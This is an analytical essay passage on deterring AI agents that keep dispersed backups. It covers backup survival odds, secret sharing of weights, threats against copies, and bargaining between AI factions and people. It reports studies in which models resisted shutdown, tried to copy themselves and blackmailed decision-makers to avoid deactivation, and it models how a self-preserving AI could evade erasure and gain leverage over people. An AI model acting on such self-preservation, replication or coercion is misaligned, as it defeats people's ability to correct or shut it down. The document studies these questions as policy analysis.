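When an attacker and a defender both invest more, the added investment can favor the attacker at low levels of spending and the defender at high levels. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* They find it in simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use software flaws. The models use contest success functions, formulas that calculate the attacker's chance of winning from each side's investment.

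In a simple example of a cyberattack, a program has five flaws, and both sides search for them equally hard. The defender repairs each flaw it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds one that the defender missed. If each side has a 10 percent chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker succeeds 38 percent of the time. At 50 percent, it succeeds 76 percent of the time. Its success rate falls to 22 percent when the chance of finding each flaw is 95 percent, and to 5 percent when that chance is 99 percent, because the defender has repaired nearly everything. A faction that has just begun to connect new sites may be near the point where attacks succeed most often, with more flaws exposed than it has had time to find.

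If an attacker and a defender increase their spending equally, dispersal can make an agent almost impossible to erase with missiles. Suppose the attacker fires two missiles at each site, and each missile has a 70 percent chance of destroying it, so a site is lost 91 percent of the time. With ten missiles against five sites, the attacker destroys them all in 62 percent of attacks. If both sides spend ten times as much, the attacker fires a hundred missiles at fifty sites and destroys them all in less than 1 percent of attacks.

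The extra copies don't necessarily make the attack less attractive, because the attacker still destroys 91 percent of the sites on average. Suppose each armed site that survives can do 20 units of damage in retaliation. If only the original five sites are armed and the attacker can't tell which they are, retaliation does 9 units of damage on average, so a strike that gains the attacker 10 is still worthwhile. If all fifty are armed, the average damage rises to 90. In this example, more spending on both sides discourages a first strike only if the defender buys launchers along with the copies.

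### Copies on neutral territory

Like the data Ukraine keeps abroad, copies in a neutral country force an attacker to choose between sparing them and making a new enemy. Suppose an attacker can reach a *q* of 0.95 only by bombing a data center in a neutral state, which adds 20 to its losses. The strike then has a net loss of 15. If the attacker spares the data center and the replica there can still order retaliation, *q* might be only 0.7. The strike then has a net loss of 20, so the neutral site deters the attack in either case.

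The result depends on what the copy does. An unpowered backup in a neutral vault threatens nobody, so the host can probably justify keeping it, but the backup won't restore command in time to retaliate. A running replica that directs missiles would protect the faction much better, but it would make the host look like a participant in the war. The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land warfare forbids countries at war from setting up equipment on neutral soil to communicate with their forces, but a neutral state need not stop them from using its ordinary telegraph and telephone lines. Either rule could arguably cover a rented server.

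The attacker might also persuade a host to unplug the replica just before a strike, by offering it money or threatening its trade. This would be harder with several hosts, since the attacker would have to persuade them all without alerting the faction. Allied countries are less likely to give in, but an attacker already at war with an alliance risks less by attacking another member.

Where the copies are kept within a country also affects the consequences of striking them. Mueller notes that a state can make its threats of escalation more believable by putting likely targets near civilians. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend the reverse, with large data centers far from cities, so that fewer people would die if sabotage escalated to missile strikes. Putting targets near civilians makes an attack less likely but more deadly. To protect its citizens, a neutral government would probably insist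 on a remote site or refuse to host the copies.

Iran targeted a commercial data center in Bahrain because of the American military work there. An attacker that sees a replica as part of the enemy's command may likewise target it in a country that considers itself neutral, so the host's status is not reliable protection.

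## What can still be threatened against an agent with backups

Dispersed copies may help a faction deter attacks on itself, but its opponents also need some way to deter the faction. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in the United States, doubt that deterrence would work on an AI system that had escaped human control. Their paper, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, argues that deterrence requires an opponent that can notice a threat, weigh the consequences and change its behavior to avoid them. They think a capable, self-preserving AI system is unlikely to respond this way. Once it could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, sanctions, legal penalties and even military force might have no effect on it.

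They make this case in a single paragraph and offer no evidence. They are more hopeful about deterring governments that use AI, provided the United States keeps inventing new ways to retaliate.

The claim that a self-preserving agent with backups can't be deterred has three premises: the agent doesn't weigh costs as people do, no attack can reach all its copies, and nobody can cut off its machines or power. But an agent that ignored costs would plan badly and probably be easy to beat, and calling it "self-preserving" implies that it has something to lose. The premise about copies is more plausible. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out that an agent replicating beyond its original machines has no single off switch. However, MIRI defines deterrence as imposing costs on an action to make it less attractive, and those costs don't have to include death.

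Suppose an attack would gain the agent *G*, and its opponents threaten it with a loss of *L*. Let *a* be the chance that it suffers this loss if it attacks, and *b* the chance that it suffers the same loss if it holds back. The threat works if (*a* − *b*) × *L* is greater than *G*. With *G* = 10, *L* = 100, *a* = 50 percent and *b* = 10 percent, attacking adds 40 to the agent's expected losses, so it does better to hold back. (These numbers are invented, like those in the later examples unless a source is named.)

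Generous and his co-authors are in effect claiming that *L* is close to zero for an agent with enough copies. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reach a similar conclusion for nearly the opposite reason. They discuss AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and have goals their owners don't share. Under current law, the owners can delete or reprogram such a system at will, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so. The system expects to lose everything even if it behaves well, so a penalty for behaving badly gives it nothing more to lose. If *a* and *b* are both 90 percent, the threat doesn't deter it, however large *L* is. To deter this agent, its opponents would also have to convince it that they will leave it alone if it holds back.

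### Losses that a backup can't restore

A version of Omohundro's chess program that wants to play as many games as possible might run on 1,000 servers and have backups all over the world. If an enemy destroyed 900 of the servers, the agent could play only a tenth as many games until it replaced them, even if every backup survived. If that took two years, it would lose the equivalent of 1.8 years of play. Stealing 50 extra servers would let it play 5 percent more games, so it would need 36 years to make up the loss.

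A threat of delay would deter an agent with plans for the next decade, but it would do little to deter one that has no rivals and expects to pursue its goals for a million years. In a war, even a patient agent has to hurry, because its enemy can use the delay to gain an advantage.

The agent may also lose the people and companies it relies on. The Los Alamos argument assumes that the agent has secured its own computing or energy, but no existing AI population could maintain its machines without human workers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that an AI system without good enough robots could pay people or companies for help, or covertly influence political leaders. Its opponents could then arrest the helpers, freeze their payments or make them a better offer.

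Another option is to threaten the resources an agent wants instead of the agent itself. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that people could build a "dead hand" system to destroy resources that AI systems value if those systems seized power. It wouldn't need to find any of the agent's copies. But people depend on many of the same resources, such as power stations and chip factories, and a false alarm could destroy them when no AI system had seized power.

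### What the agent counts as survival

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveler on Earth, destroys his body and builds an exact replica on Mars. In another version, the machine leaves the traveler alive but with a failing heart, so he can talk to his replica before he dies. Parfit argued that dying while the replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival. He thought what matters is that someone continues the traveler's memories, intentions and character, whether or not that someone is strictly the same person.

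Parfit also thought these connections come in degrees. By that reasoning, an agent restored from an hour-old backup has lost almost nothing, while one restored from a year-old backup has lost more. He was arguing about what people have reason to care about, and a digital agent might care about something else. The table shows how the force of a threat would change with what the agent cares about.

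| Threat | Agent wants any copy to survive | Each instance wants to survive itself | Agent cares only about its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy one running instance | Weak | Strong for that instance | Weak |
| Destroy 90% of its hardware | Weak if a backup is safe | Strong, unless the instance in charge is safe | Strong if the goals need hardware |
| Destroy every copy | Strong | Strong | Strong, unless another agent has the same goals |

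Sotala suggested that an agent that values only its goals would sacrifice copies of itself. Even if so, its opponents can still threaten whatever those goals require. An agent that wants only for at least one copy to survive is the hardest to threaten with partial losses, because one safe disk may satisfy it. It would also have little reason to fight for anything beyond that disk.

Training can change what a model treats as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on short exchanges about what the word "I" refers to. Five versions of each model learned to identify with their weights, running instance, model family, goal and preferences, respectively. The training examples expressed no wish to survive.

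Models became more likely to reject a proposal that would end whatever they identified with. Rejections rose by 52 percentage points when models that identified with their running instance considered a plan to end it, and by 45 points when models that identified with their weights considered a plan to delete every copy of them. Rejections rose by only 8 points when models that identified with their goal considered a plan to replace it.

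Hao and Ho also asked the models to approve their own shutdown, with an identical copy taking over their work. The original models approved 47 percent of the time. The four versions whose identity a copy could share approved between 74 and 95 percent of the time, while the version that identified with a single instance approved 11 percent of the time. Approval among models that identified with their weights fell from 74 percent to 18 percent when the replacement was an unrelated model.

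The same four versions approved making an extra copy of themselves 42 to 53 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the original models and 24 percent for the single-instance version. A developer who wants threats to work on a model therefore faces a trade-off. A model taught to identify with a single instance may fear shutdown more and want to copy itself less, but it may also resist legitimate shutdowns. In these tests, the models only answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and each version came from a single training run.

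Researchers at Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research have seen models resist shutdown in tests and, in a few cases, try to copy themselves to another machine. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) cautions that this doesn't mean current systems want to survive.

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* tests threats more directly. It builds on earlier simulations in which models blackmailed decision-makers to avoid deactivation. In the new experiment, three models from 2025 were told the probability of an audit, which varied from 0 to 95 percent. Stating a higher probability reduced harmful behavior by 18 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. Telling the models that other agent instances would be deactivated had no consistent effect, although the models generally acknowledged the consequence.

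This is some evidence that AI systems respond to a higher *a*, but it is hard to tell what the models were responding to. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, behaved about as well when told that the situation was only a test as when told that an audit was very likely. It may have treated any mention of an audit as a sign of a test.

### Copies in enemy hands

Extra copies make an agent harder to erase but easier to steal. Suppose a faction keeps a full copy of the agent at each of twenty sites, and each site has a 5 percent chance of capture during a war. If the captures are independent, the chance that the enemy gets at least one copy is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

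If a captured copy includes the agent's state, it may reveal plans, keys and the locations of other sites. Much of this will soon be out of date, but the weights stay useful until the faction retrains the agent. An enemy can use them to prepare for battles and to practice negotiating against an exact copy of the agent, which human diplomats can't do with a human leader. Suppose the agent demands 60 percent of a disputed territory but would accept 40 to avoid a war. The enemy could discover this by running the copy through a thousand mock negotiations, then offer 41.

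The agent could respond by making some of its choices at random. It could also retrain itself after a theft, but this takes time and might change the goals it was trying to protect.

Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, protects stored copies much better. It works like the erasure coding example with points on a line, except that only the line's starting height is the secret and the engineer picks the slope at random. A thief needs two points to work out the secret, and learns nothing about it from one, because a line through a single point could start at any height. With a more complicated curve, the engineer can require any ten of twenty fragments to recover the secret.

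If each site has a 5 percent chance of being captured in a war, the chance that the enemy gets ten or more fragments is about 1 in 90 million. But each fragment is as large as the secret, so splitting the weights this way would save no space. It is easier to encrypt the weights, store the encrypted file at every site, and split only the short key that unlocks it.

Requiring more fragments also makes the faction more likely to lose access to its own backups. The table compares two levels of damage, assuming twenty sites that each have a 5 percent chance of capture.

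| Fragments needed | Chance that the enemy gets enough | Chance that enough survive if each site has a 50% chance | Chance that enough survive if each site has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full copies) | 64% | almost 100% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 7.5% | almost 100% | 96% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 99.4% | 76% |
| 10 | about 1 in 90 million | 59% | 5% |

Five fragments would be a reasonable compromise if the faction expected to lose about half its sites. If it expected to lose more, it might accept a greater risk of theft. The figures would be much worse if one traitor or software flaw could give an attacker access to many sites at once, as is also true for the survival of ordinary copies.

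Secret sharing doesn't protect a running instance, because the machines running it normally have to hold the whole model in usable form. If a faction splits its backup key among twenty sites but runs replicas at five others, each with a 5 percent chance of capture, the enemy has a 23 percent chance of getting a usable copy. Almost all that risk comes from the replicas. The faction could design its servers to erase their memory if anyone broke in, but a false alarm would then shut down a working replica.

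### Holding a copy hostage

An enemy that captures a copy of an agent could threaten to delete it, change its goals or, if it can suffer, torture it. The threat would matter little to an agent that only wants some copy to survive. An agent that cares how every copy is treated would be in a worse position than a government whose citizens are held hostage, because the captor could create a million hostages by copying one stolen file.

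An agent has a good reason not to pay a captor who is mistreating a copy of it. Unlike a kidnapper who releases a person, a captor who returns a file can keep another copy, and has no reliable way to prove that none remains. Suppose the agent would give up 50 to end the mistreatment for good, and the captor asks for 10. Paying once looks worthwhile, but if the captor repeats the demand every month, the agent will have paid more than 50 within six months.

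The models in *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* showed no consistent response to threats against other instances, so taking those instances hostage might not have influenced them much. But the models' instructions presented the deactivations as a consequence of misconduct, and nobody was demanding anything in exchange for the instances' safety.

Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems discusses a defense called a surrogate goal. The agent arranges to respond to threats against something worthless just as it would to threats against what it values. A captor can then threaten the worthless thing and get the same concessions. If bargaining fails and the captor carries out the threat, the agent loses nothing important. The defense works only if the captor believes that the agent responds this way, and a captured copy might provide proof.

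### Threats against people

A digital agent can threaten people with harms that it wouldn't suffer directly, such as disease and hunger. Salib and Goldstein use a simple model of war to explain why the two sides might still settle. In the model, people and AI systems each have an even chance of winning, and the war destroys 20 percent of what they are fighting over. Each side can expect 40 percent of the original total from a war, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than that.

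Their model assumes that a war would cause equal losses on both sides, but backups could make the losses very unequal. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 units, and a war would cause losses worth 5 units to the AI faction and 40 to people, because people would die while the agents would restart from backups. If each side has an even chance of winning all 100 units, the faction can expect 45 from a war and people can expect 10. Both sides would then do better to settle than to fight if the faction's share is between 45 and 90. A settlement in the middle of this range gives the faction 67.5, compared with 50 if losses were equal, although it is no more likely to win.

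Generous, Cook and Pruet also suggest that states may go to war more readily if autonomous systems do most of the fighting, since fewer of their people would die. A faction that risks only machines could make more threats and would have less reason to back down.

A faction that depends on human workers loses much of this advantage. If a war would kill the people who maintain its machines, the faction might lose 35 instead of 5. It could then expect only 15 from fighting, and the middle of the range would fall to 52.5.

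Backups would also give less of an advantage to an agent whose human principals care about their population. A state that has handed command to software still has cities that an enemy can threaten, so a war may harm it as much as it would any other state. Backups give the most bargaining power to a group of self-sufficient digital agents with no human principals. A ruler in a deep bunker who doesn't care what happens to the people outside might gain nearly as much.

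Backups could also make it easier to end a war. A human leader who expects execution may fight on after the war is lost. An agent that only wants some copy of itself to survive could surrender in return for a promise to preserve its weights, and storing them would cost the winner very little. To trust the promise, the agent might want a neutral country to hold the weights. The winner might worry that someone would restart the agent later.

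### Giving the agent something to lose

Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. In their model, people and AI systems each decide whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with less than if neither had.

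Salib and Goldstein doubt that a legal right not to be deleted would be enough. Respecting it would cost people money, so AI systems would expect people to take it away eventually.

Trade has better prospects because both sides gain from it. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth slightly more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. A government can also take away an AI system's property and future profits from trade, even if the system has many backups. Salib and Goldstein suggest making the rights conditional on AI systems not using their wealth to become more dangerous.

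This works only if both sides expect the trade to last. The model weights later gains the same as immediate ones, and Salib and Goldstein say that discounting them would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But if later gains are discounted heavily enough, no number of exchanges is sufficient. If every exchange has a 0.1 percent chance of being the last, the expected total from trade is only 3,000, so attacking is still the better choice. Trade is worth more than attacking only if that chance is below 0.06 percent. Salib and Goldstein call their numbers schematic, and larger gains from each exchange would make peace easier to sustain.

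Even when trade is worth more than war, mutual fear could lead to an attack, so the rights would also have to give each side reason to believe that the other means to keep trading.

They would not give AI systems a right to replicate. Copies could soon outnumber people, and if they coordinated, they might no longer have enough reason to cooperate with humans. A backup on a disk doesn't add to the working population, so the law could treat it differently. The distinction would be hard to enforce, because anyone with suitable machines can turn a backup into a running copy.

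Salib and Goldstein treat copies that have identical goals and can coordinate as one decision-maker. If the copies lose contact or their goals diverge, an agreement with one may not bind the others. If 1,000 independent copies each have a 0.1 percent chance per year of breaking a peace agreement, the chance that at least one breaks it within a year is 63 percent.

Clifton's agenda considers whether AI systems could make their promises more credible by letting each other inspect their code. Such inspection might help two AI factions reach an agreement, but could also make their threats more credible. A dispersed agent would be especially hard to inspect, because it could show a peaceful copy while hiding a different one elsewhere.

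Trade would do little to restrain an AI system that could defeat humanity with almost no losses and had no use for human labor. Salib and Goldstein accept this but think only an extremely powerful system would meet those conditions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is less optimistic, arguing that agreements between people tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, and that sufficiently intelligent AI systems might change that.

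### Knowing whom to punish

A government has to identify an attacker before it can punish them. Satellites can detect missile launches, and scientists can help trace nuclear material. Generous et al. warn that AI could make other attacks much harder to trace, including cyberattacks and diseases that spread for a long time before anyone notices. An attacker could also use AI to spread false evidence about who was responsible.

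Copying makes it even harder to work out who is responsible for an attack. If a model's weights are public, investigators who find the model on a captured server still don't know who gave it orders. Even if the model is secret, they may not be able to tell whether its owner, a thief or a copy acting alone launched the attack.

RAND explored this problem in four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Policy analysts and current and former officials played senior members of the US National Security Council. At the start, a cyberattack had disrupted vehicles, robots, water and power across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. The players had to advise the president without knowing who was responsible.

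They wanted very different responses depending on who was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before China could move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If it was a rogue AI system, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help, so wrongly blaming it could have started a war with the country whose cooperation they needed most.

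In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had launched the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and had taken over factories. They didn't communicate and had no known motives, so even knowing who was responsible, the players couldn't tell what the agents feared losing or how to deter them. The players wanted to understand the agents' goals better and find a way to communicate with them. They also wanted to capture and analyze copies, which might have shown what the agents valued and therefore what to threaten.

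The exercise is better evidence about what officials would need to know than about what a rogue AI system would do. RAND wrote the uncertainty and the silent agents into the scenario, and about two-thirds of the fifty players were analysts. The players did find some measures that would make another attack less likely to succeed even if nobody identified the attacker, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

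Deterrence by punishment is more sensitive to mistakes about who attacked. Suppose an agent would gain 10 from an attack, and a government threatens to destroy hardware worth 100 to it. If the agent attacks, it has a 60 percent chance of being punished. If it doesn't, others will probably attack anyway, and it has a 50 percent chance of being punished by mistake. Attacking therefore adds only 10 to its expected losses, which equals its gain, so the threat barely deters it. If better investigation cut the chance of mistaken punishment to 10 percent, attacking would add 50 to its expected losses, and the same threat would be a strong deterrent.
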